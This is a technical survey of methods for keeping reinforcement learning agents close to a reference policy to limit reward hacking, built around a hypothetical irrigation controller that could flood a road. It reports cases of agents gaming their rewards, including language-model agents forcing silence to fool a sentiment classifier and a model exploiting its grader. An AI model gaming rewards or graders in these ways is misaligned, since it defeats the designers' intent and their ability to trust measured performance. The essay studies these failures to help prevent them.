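Glucose control is the clearest example of small changes in action adding up. To save money, the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The action distributions remain close, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The agent did no better than the reference policy with an action penalty of any weight, but with an occupancy penalty it closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

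The advantage is smaller elsewhere. Both penalties worked well in traffic, and in the pandemic simulator the occupancy penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap. Penalizing state occupancy alone, without actions, was unreliable in traffic. One such version had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

The results also depend on using the true reward to pick the best weight, which a real designer couldn't do. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

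An occupancy penalty is harder to compute because the occupancy ratio has no simple formula, whereas the action probabilities can be read directly from the two policies. *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization* (ORPO) trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio. ORPO retrains it throughout learning on fresh episodes from both policies. The irrigation controller has only a log, so it would have to predict its own occupancy with a model, which may be least accurate about the states that matter most.

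### Why the penalties coincide for single-turn chatbots

Developers commonly train chatbots with a KL penalty on actions. The argument above does not apply to a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because its state distribution cannot shift. The state is the prompt, which comes from a fixed dataset, and the action is the whole response. Laidlaw and colleagues show that any f-divergence between the occupancy measures then equals the average divergence between the responses.

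We can also treat each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. The equivalence still holds for KL divergence, because each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens and nothing else affects the text. The KL divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token, which is the maximum the data processing inequality allows.

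The two penalties stop being equivalent when the environment responds to the agent. A user's reply or a tool's output is partly random, and different actions can lead to the same result, as when two different commands delete the same file. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

The choice of divergence can matter even when the penalties coincide. For the chatbot, a chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81. Chi-squared rises more steeply with the probability ratio, so it gives a much larger penalty to text that the reference model would almost never write.

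### When the good policy is further away than the flood

An occupancy penalty lowers the score of every unfamiliar policy, including good ones. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether some positive penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and a policy trained on the flawed reward. They compared these three fixed policies in each of four gridworlds.

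Let $J$ be the measured return of each policy and $D$ its distance from the reference policy. If the hacking policy has the highest measured return and is also further away than the good policy, the weight has to satisfy

$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{good}}} < \lambda < \frac{J_{\text{good}}-J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{good}}}.$$

Suppose the operators have a measured return of 7, the best irrigation policy 8 and the flood 10. If the best irrigation policy is at distance 1, it beats the operators only when the weight is below 1. It can then beat the flood only if the flood is more than three times as far away.

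The table gives the percentage of ten random seeds in which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues converted each policy's estimated action values into probabilities in two ways. The first smoothly favored better actions, and the second chose a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Action choice | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
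|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | root chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action, 5% random | root chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Best action, 5% random | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, a suitable weight existed in about a quarter of cases. The penalty had succeeded earlier in a tomato gridworld, but with a different kind of reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action, so the best policy was close to it by construction. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference policy trained in a version of the world without the flaw, and its skills transferred imperfectly. An occupancy penalty seems to work best when the reference policy is already a slightly worse version of the best policy.

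The test is also a little unfair to ORPO because Opryshko and colleagues didn't train any policy with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that improved on the reference policy without matching the best one.

Their own method filters the training data instead of penalizing distance. Each time the agent observes a new transition, it simulates a short period of further training with and without that transition. It then scores the two resulting policies with its current value estimate, and discards the transition if learning from it would lower the score. In the four gridworlds and three robot tasks, agents using this method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data with no reward hacking in it. The irrigation log contains floods with perfect sensor readings, so a controller that started from this log could learn to value floods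 before the checks began.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO optimizes a single proxy reward minus a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead seeks the policy that performs best under the worst-case reward function among those with a given correlation to the proxy. This resembles planning for the worst-case transition kernel, except that the uncertainty set contains reward functions.

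The worst case has a simple formula. Under the reference policy, any true reward with correlation $\rho$ can be written, after rescaling, as

$$Z = \rho\tilde Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W,$$

where $W$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. An adversary can choose only $W$, and does the most harm by making it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. If the average rescaled proxy reward under the new policy is $\tilde z$, the worst possible average of $Z$ is

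$$\rho\tilde z - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \tilde z^2}.$$

Subtracting $\tilde z^2$ makes this exact, whereas ORPO's bound is slightly pessimistic. For the gate, the formula gives a loss of 0.065 per step, compared with 0.068 from ORPO's bound. The formula matches the true loss because the intended reward happens to be the worst one that the correlation allows.

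In tests on the same kinds of environment, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and comparable true rewards. The tests also showed that ORPO's policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never reaches, where the penalty should have been infinite. This happened because the discriminator had received too few updates to distinguish those pairs. Training it longer reduced the visits considerably.

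This limitation is awkward because such pairs are the main reason to have the penalty. The paper proves that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the guaranteed error bound may require sixteen times as much data. The worst-case scores also leave out episodes that visit unseen pairs, since the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The designer still has to choose the correlation, and the best values found ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

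### Whether the agent can stay in dense data

A hard threshold on action probabilities can prevent the gradual accumulation by ruling out opening the gate. It can still fail if an action that is common in the data leads to a state with no data.

Suppose the recordings were shorter and often ended just after an operator filled a storage pond. Filling the pond makes up 5% of the log. A full pond overflows onto the road at the next step, whatever the controller does, but the recording has usually stopped by then, so no flooded state-action pair makes up more than 0.1% of the log. A rule that requires a density of at least 1% lets the controller fill the pond but permits no action at the next step.

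Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, proposed judging an action by the lowest data density the agent will have to pass through from then on. The idea comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function assigns each state an energy that a controller can always keep from rising, so the system never has to leave the region around a stable point. Kang and colleagues replace the stable point with the data. For an environment without randomness, where action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to $f(s,a)$, and for data with density $p_D$, they define

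$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \left[-\ln p_D(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A high value of $G$ means that the agent will run into sparse data however well it chooses its later actions. If $G(s,a) \le -\ln c$, the agent can take action $a$ and then stay at a density of at least $c$ forever. As long as it keeps choosing actions that satisfy this condition, each new state will have at least one such action available.

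An agent can compute $G$ in much the same way as Q-learning computes values. It starts with $G(s,a) = -\ln p_D(s,a)$ and repeatedly applies the update

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\ln p_D(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(f(s,a),a')\right\}.$$

Each round extends the lookahead by one step. For filling the pond, $G$ starts at $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$. Every action on the flooded road has a value of at least $-\ln 0.001 = 6.9$, so after one round the value for filling the pond is also at least 6.9. This is above the threshold of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$, so the controller does not fill the pond.

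Planning further ahead with an ordinary density rule doesn't solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset on a number line where the agent earns reward for moving right. The data are dense in both directions for exactly the length of the horizon. The left side has a place to stop, while on the right the data thin out and contain no moves back. The planner goes right and gets stuck, even with perfect knowledge of the environment and the data density. An agent constrained by $G$ stays in dense data.

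These guarantees weaken when the agent has to learn $G$ from data. The theory mostly uses a version with a discount factor $\gamma$, in which the guaranteed log-density after $t$ steps is $\gamma^{-t}\ln c$, before subtracting further error terms. With $c = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the guaranteed density falls to about 0.000003 after 100 steps. Without discounting, the guaranteed density doesn't decay, but the proof needs an extra assumption about how quickly the system settles down.

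Kang and colleagues tested the method on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated diabetic patient. A planner used a model learned from a fixed dataset to choose its next few actions, subject to one of three constraints: the Lyapunov density model, an ordinary density threshold, or a limit on disagreement among several learned models. With each constraint at its best threshold, the Lyapunov constraint performed best on all three tasks. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The hopping robot fell over under a loose Lyapunov constraint, reached its target under a moderate one, and stood still under a strict one.

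The method resembles reachability-based impact penalties, since both depend on what the agent will still be able to do after an action. An impact penalty compares the agent's options with a baseline, whereas a Lyapunov density model compares them with the data. The model protects the coverage condition but not the reward condition. For example, if the operators had flooded the road often, the controller would have good data on floods, and the constraint would let it cause one.

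### Constraining states and freeing actions

The opposite approach is to ignore the logged actions and require only that the agent move to a logged state. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for environments without randomness. Their agent learns a value $Q(s,s')$ for moving from one state to the next, and chooses the best next state among those that are in the data and within reach in one step:

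$$Q(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma \max_{s''} Q(s',s'').$$

The maximum covers only logged states $s''$ that the agent can reach from $s'$. Every logged transition ends in a reachable logged state, so this rule allows everything that a restriction to logged state-action pairs allows, and possibly more. Hepburn and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is never worse than the one the stricter restriction produces. The rule also needs less data, because a log that covers every state is enough, even if it doesn't cover every action in each state.

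A maze with four short recorded paths, which together cover 57 cells, illustrates the difference. An agent restricted to logged state-action pairs reached the goal from 11 of those cells. The state-constrained agent reached it from all 57 because it could step from one recorded path to a neighboring one. It already knew that adjacent cells are reachable, which helped it do this.

In most environments the agent has to learn which states are reachable. The practical version, StaCQ, trains one model to predict which action would lead from $s$ to $s'$ and another to predict the state that action leads to. If the predicted state is close enough to $s'$, StaCQ treats $s'$ as reachable from $s$. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, StaCQ's average score was 90.4, compared with 83.7 for RAMBO and lower scores for BCQ and TD3+BC. On the AntMaze tasks, it averaged 51.6, below the 63.0 of IQL, a method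 that never evaluates actions missing from the dataset.

For the irrigation controller, a state constraint would allow the 40% valve setting that no operator ever used, if the models can predict its effect. But it would also allow the flood, because flooded states appear in the log, the gate leads straight to them, and StaCQ ignores how rare a logged state is. StaCQ would learn its rewards from the moisture sensors, so it would rate the flooded road as the best state within reach.

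## Whether closeness to a policy still binds in unprecedented situations

The gate calculations so far used the operators' exact action probabilities. A designer who has only a log doesn't know those probabilities, and so usually uses an *imitator*, a model that predicts what the operators would do, as the reference policy. Its predictions are least reliable where the log has no data.

Suppose the imitator estimates separately, for each situation, how often the operators open the gate, and starts by treating every frequency as equally likely. After $n$ recorded steps in a situation without an opening, its estimate is $1/(n+2)$. This is 0.0001 for a situation with 9,998 recorded steps and 0.5 for one the log doesn't contain. The second estimate is reasonable without data, but it would let the controller open the gate with probability 0.5 without any penalty.

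Real imitators generalize from one situation to another and do better than this. However, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal imitator assigns enough probability to bad behavior for a strong optimizer to exploit.

### Close to the imitator but not to the operators

Their simplest example needs only one action. Let $\tau$ be the trusted policy, $\beta$ the imitator and $\pi$ the learned policy. Suppose the operators never open the gate, the imitator opens it with probability 0.01 per step, and the controller copies the imitator exactly. Then

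$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)=-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\infty.$$

The controller and the operators are both very close to the imitator, yet the controller floods the road in 63% of 100-step episodes and the operators never do. This can happen however close both are to the imitator, as long as the divergence between the operators and the imitator isn't zero.

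The cause is the direction of the divergence. Maximum likelihood training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$, which is an average over what the operators do. An imitator's loss rises sharply if it rules out something the operators habitually do, but barely changes if it allows something they never do. The penalty on the controller averages over what the controller does, and the controller may choose exactly the actions that the imitator allows but the operators never take. A quantilizer that draws its plans from an imitator has the same weakness.

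### A near-optimal policy at a fixed price

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. Its prior includes every policy that a computer program can express and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the trusted policy's actions, and its prediction $\xi$ is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. The agent has one long lifetime. Trusted people choose its first actions, and the KL limit covers all its later ones.

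Suppose the river gauge has never passed three meters. For any program that fits the log, there is a second program that behaves identically until the gauge passes three meters and from then on searches for the plan with the highest measured return. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its prior weight is about $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. Conditioning on the log doesn't change this ratio, because both programs assign the same probability to every recorded action.

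This works for every program in the mixture. When the gauge passes three meters, the switching programs therefore hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the planner gives it, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{planner}}\,\|\,\xi)\le \Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta = d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h)).$$

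Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the utility function, $E$ is the unprecedented event, and $d$ is a constant for the planning code. The last term is a number that tells the planner when to stop searching. It combines the target return $v$ with the probability $\xi(h)$ of the history so far, and $v$ can be anything below the optimum. (Cohen and colleagues divide by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true.)

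If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, a near-optimal policy would diverge by at most 13.9 nats. A more realistic 1,000 bits would raise that limit to 693 nats, which no designer would allow in a 100-step episode. But the limit applies to the total divergence over the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long that is. Averaged over a million steps, it is 0.0007 nats per step, about a fiftieth of the gate-opening controller's divergence in the earlier example.

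The controller doesn't have to cause the event. It can copy the imitator exactly until the river rises, using none of its divergence budget, and then use all of it. The bound doesn't depend on how cautious the operators are, so if the best measured return requires a flood, the theorem allows one even if no operator would ever cause it.

### Why more data hardly raises the safe limit

To rule out near-optimal behavior, a designer has to set the KL limit below the divergence that such behavior requires. A longer log raises that divergence only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the log lengthens, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

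The proof uses events of the form "it is now step $T$", which are always unprecedented and sometimes very simple. For example, there is always a power of two between step $k$ and step $2k$, which a program can specify by its exponent alone. After a million recorded steps the next exponent is 20, and after a trillion it is 40. Writing 40 instead of 20 takes about one more bit, so a million times as much data increases the divergence from switching at such a step by roughly 0.7 nats.

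Total variation does worse than KL. If the designer limits the total variation between the distributions over whole futures, the best policy within the limit makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the given utility. This holds even when the reference is the trusted policy itself, because moving a unit of probability costs the same wherever it goes. With a limit of 0.05, the controller can flood the road in 5% of episodes even if the operators never would. A finite KL divergence from the operators' true policy would rule this out. (A chi-squared penalty charges far more than KL for the switch to the planner, up to about a million for a 20-bit switch.)

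### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In each 256-token episode, the agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's side. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1. Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

With a fixed penalty per token, either the agent found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. These budgets average only 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token.

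The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages, which led the student to reply with empty messages too. The classifier scored these replies as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agents limited to 20 nats of KL divergence also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Those limited to 10 nats could not force silence every time.

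GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the first in each pair won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty messages still stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The researchers conclude that developers should think about total KL.

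The experiment is small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. Nobody measured how often real teachers go silent. Cohen and colleagues argue that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000 and that silence like this must be rarer in real conversations. That is plausible for the 10-nat agents, but 20 nats corresponds to one in 485 million, and intuition isn't much help in judging whether silence is rarer than that. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple *because* a short program can search for them.

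### What would have to hold for a trained network

One step of the proof applies to any learner. A log without high water has no record of how the operators act in high water, so the imitator's prediction there depends on its built-in biases. The other steps require stronger assumptions about the imitator and the agent.

The total penalty for a long run of odd actions is roughly fixed only if the imitator remembers what has happened. Suppose a controller takes 100 odd actions in a row, each with probability 0.01 under an imitator that looks only at the current state. The total penalty is 460 nats. If the imitator instead concludes after three odd actions that more will follow, and gives each of the rest a probability of 0.99, the total is about 15 nats. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, which is why the penalty for silence was small. An irrigation imitator without memory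 would be much harder to exploit this way, but a flood takes only one action. Opening the gate once, at a probability of 0.0001, adds 9.2 nats, and the flood requires no further unlikely actions.

A network would also have to leave noticeable probability on simple but inhuman behavior in situations that are new to it. The Solomonoff imitator allows that the operators might change their habits at step 1,048,576, but there is little reason to expect a trained network to do the same. A network is more likely to leave such probability in genuinely new conditions. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

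Finally, training has to find the policy. An agent that learns from its own samples will rarely try something that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, unless smaller steps toward it also earn more reward.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter doubted that imitation is the weak point, arguing that if we can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, since we could recognize a cure for malaria even if we would not have taken the steps toward it ourselves. The first objection seems to miss part of the problem, because good extrapolation is not enough. An imitator that gives normal behavior a probability of 99.9999% in high water is extrapolating almost perfectly, but an agent could still choose the remaining one-in-a-million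 behavior with a divergence of 13.8 nats.

Another comment compared the silent teacher to the small changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested checking KL at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of the whole text. By the data processing inequality, the extra checks would be redundant if KL were measured against the operators' true probabilities, but they might catch something when it is measured against a learned imitator. The commenter had not tested this.

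### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one that can ask the demonstrator to act when it is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this design for a learner that cannot start over after a mistake. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

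Suppose the set contains two models, which agree almost completely in ordinary weather. In high water they differ:

| | Open valve | Close valve | Open gate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the operators' true policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the operators do. Since KL divides by the reference probability, the learner's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the operators. Limiting the first therefore limits the second, which removes the problem in the one-action example. The true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight.

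The cost is the questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so asking becomes rare in the long run. But with three actions, a prior weight of 0.001 and $\alpha=0.00001$ (which keeps the true policy in the set with 99% probability), the bound is about $7\times10^{19}$, which is too large to help plan an operator's working hours.

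The imitator can do far better in practice than the bound guarantees. In a toy problem, it recommended restaurants on behalf of a travel agent whose clients quit if the recommendations looked wrong. It had about half a million models of the travel agent. On average over 20 runs, it asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 steps, compared with a bound of about $10^{50}$, and no client quit in any run.

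Under a second guarantee, the imitator is unlikely to cause a bad event if the demonstrator would almost never cause it. With the settings above and 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events that the operators would cause with probability below about $e^{-90{,}000{,}000}$. In practice, the guarantee therefore covers only things the operators would never do. If the operators open the gate once in 10,000 steps, asking them doesn't remove the risk, because they might open it when asked.

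Both guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models, and the designer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues consider an ensemble of networks a possible approximation but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, because every network might fail to account for the same possibility.

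In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent instead acts alone if the current state is close to one where it has already asked a mentor, and asks otherwise. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over the whole run, so the objective multiplies the chances of surviving each step. Because small risks accumulate, as they do with the gate, the agent's total excess risk has to shrink toward zero, not just its average. How well this rule worked for the irrigation controller would depend on how closeness was measured. If the measure ignored the river gauge, the controller would treat high water as familiar and act without asking.

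### Which language models still train with a KL penalty

Published training recipes no longer fit Cohen and colleagues' 2024 description of all cutting-edge language models as agents with a KL penalty toward a predictive model. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), developers commonly penalize divergence from the initial model to stop the agent from over-optimizing a learned reward model. But much of the recent training for reasoning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, and many developers have dropped the penalty for this kind of training.

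*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, calls removing the KL penalty common practice and says that doing so led to neither over-optimization nor instability. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also omits the penalty and says that recent large open systems have converged on that choice. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it for a practical reason, because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty, with a corrected estimator, but varies its strength by domain and finds that mathematics may do better with a weak penalty or none. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the Kimi models kept the penalty for stability.

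Dropping the penalty makes some sense if its purpose is to protect the reward condition. A learned reward model is reliable only for text like its training data, but a program that checks a sum gives the right result however unusual the working is. Many recipes still clip the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that produced the samples. Like TRPO's constraint, clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can end up from where it started. Some recipes keep a KL penalty but update its reference policy during training, which has a similar effect.

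Some evidence supports keeping a KL penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO, a standard algorithm, collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end. However, these runs started from scratch, and KL was measured from the policy that had just generated the samples, not from a fixed reference. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep a fixed reference. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted toward high rewards, as in the $w=1$ case of Han and colleagues' formula. Without the penalty, any policy that always gives a top-scoring response is optimal, so the objective doesn't favor ordinary responses over bizarre ones with the same score.

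Verifiable rewards can also be flawed. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularization learned to exploit its grader and did so 49.8% of the time. A strong KL penalty cut this to zero, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, since its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

### Staying close without a penalty

Even without a KL penalty, training on a model's own samples may keep it fairly close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed example answers. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement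 learning preserved older skills much better. On the science questions, where the paper compared several algorithms, those that used the model's own samples changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation starts with a reward that is either 0 or 1. If we sample from the current policy and keep only the successes, we get the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that policy among all those that always succeed. The divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the current policy's success rate. They prove that, for a convex family of policies and under some regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting one.

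It is uncertain how far this extends. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test frontier-scale models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO produced a smaller KL shift and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. Both papers focus on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and measure it on prompts from the new task. Those prompts are familiar, and this direction of KL is the lenient one in the gate example, where it was 0.01 for a controller that flooded the road in most episodes.

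The successful policy closest to the original can be disastrous. Suppose the irrigation reward is 1 only if the moisture stays exactly on target for the second half of the episode, and only a flood achieves this. The operators' policy succeeds in 1% of episodes. If training starts from their policy and converges as the theorem describes, the resulting controller floods the road every time, yet its distance from the operators' policy is only 4.6 nats.

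## Whether low impact keeps the agent's model valid

The case for impact penalties relied on a bound that assumes a model's error grows only with distance from the baseline, whatever action the agent takes. That assumption can fail, because a model may be accurate about a large change if the log contains many examples of it, and inaccurate about a small one if the log contains none.

### Four actions at two farms

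Consider two farms where an episode lasts one day. At the first, as before, the operators almost never open the gate. At the second, nobody uses the road in the daytime. The operators open the gate at the start of 95% of days, and a contractor drains the road overnight. Neither farm's controller can drain the road, so at both farms a flood lasts until the episode ends.

The table gives two numbers for each of four actions. The first is the KL divergence at that step if the controller takes the action with certainty, which equals $-\ln$ of the operators' probability of taking it. The second is the stepwise relative reachability penalty in the three-state model (dry field, moist field, flooded road). The operators choose the usual valve setting 95% of the time when the field is dry.

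| Action | Policy-divergence penalty | Impact penalty | Is the model reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual valve setting (familiar, small effect) | permits (0.05) | permits (0.0033) | yes |
| Gate at the second farm (familiar, large effect) | permits (0.05) | discourages (0.63) | yes |
| Untried 40% valve setting (unfamiliar, apparently small effect) | forbids (infinite) | permits (0.0033) | only if the flow formula is right |
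| Gate at the first farm (unfamiliar, large effect) | discourages (9.2) | discourages (0.63) | no |

The two penalties differ in the middle rows. At the second farm the log contains thousands of floods, so the model's L1 error might be 0.01 whether the road is wet or dry. The simulation lemma then limits the error in the return to 0.45. The impact bound, which allowed for an error of about 2 on a flooded road, gives 81 for the same policy. The impact penalty therefore guards against a large model error that doesn't exist here, and may keep the farm from getting its daily flood. A designer who knew how good the model was could set $K$ to zero, but the bound would then give no reason to penalize impact.

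The 40% setting is the opposite case. The controller predicts its effect with a formula for the flow through a valve. Suppose the formula gets the flow right but omits that the pipe vibrates at this setting and that, with probability 0.05 per step, a joint bursts and floods the road. The predicted impact is 0.0033 per step, but the true expected impact is 0.035. A controller that uses this setting all day floods the road on 99.4% of days. Its model error in an ordinary state is 0.1 instead of the 0.01 assumed in the impact bound, so the bound of 0.45 no longer holds.

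The policy-divergence penalty does well in this comparison partly because the controller's model comes mainly from the log. If the formula were complete, the penalty would rule out an action whose effect the controller could predict accurately. That case was the best example in favor of impact penalties.

In the on-distribution argument, the size of the agent's impact is only a proxy for what the designer cares about, which is model error. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar case at a chemical plant, where the mass of waste is a proxy for harm. If the penalty depends on that mass, the controller has a reason to choose a reaction that releases little waste, even if most of it is toxic.

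### Changes the model leaves out

The controller predicted a small impact for the 40% setting because its model was wrong. So a penalty meant to keep the model valid works only where the model is already valid. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent uses its imperfect model both to predict the baseline and to predict how far an action departs from it.

The circularity is worst when the state omits a variable. If the first farm's model left out the road, its only states would be dry field and moist field. In the log, an open gate leaves the field moist, and moist fields nearly always dry out. Opening the gate and opening the valve would then both have a predicted impact of 0.005, because they lead to the same modeled state, and no value of $\lambda$ could separate them.

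In an example from *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), a robot pushes a box across a room. Its model includes the reward for moving the box but not the effect on a rug, so the robot dirties the rug without penalty. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that attainable-utility and future-task methods assume the agent's state representation is good enough to calculate the deviation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned that the impact measures of the time were probably sensitive to the choice of state variables.

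Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing an effect from recognizing it as a problem. A robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall without any information that people mind scratches. Impact penalties handle this well because they don't need a list of undesirable effects, but the robot still has to detect the scratch.

### When the model improves

A better model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because changing the model can change how impact is measured. Naiff and Goel worry that as an agent learns more about the world, its concept of low impact could come to differ from the human one.

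The first farm shows how this could happen. With the three-state model and $\lambda = 4$, irrigation had a return of 7.9 after the penalty and the flood had 7.5. Suppose the model then learns to distinguish 1,000 patterns of standing water on the road, each equally likely when the gate opens and each permanent. The flood still makes the dry and moist fields unreachable, but relative reachability averages that loss over every state in the model, and there are now 1,002 states instead of three. The controller also loses access to the other 999 flood patterns, but it never had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing any one of them. The predicted impact of opening the gate falls from 0.63 to 0.0028. After the penalty, the flood now has a return of 9.99 and irrigation about 8, so the controller opens the gate even though neither the world nor $\lambda$ has changed.

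Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback. That would prevent the dilution if the weights were attached to things such as a usable road rather than to individual states of the agent's current model. But somebody would then have to decide which things matter, and impact penalties were appealing partly because they didn't require that decision.

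More detail can also make trivial changes look enormous. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will therefore shift the planets' orbits significantly within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be minor in comparison.

They propose teaching a separate classifier what people consider high-impact, after the world model has been learned and without altering it. This would keep the measure stable as long as the world model stayed the same. They acknowledge that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

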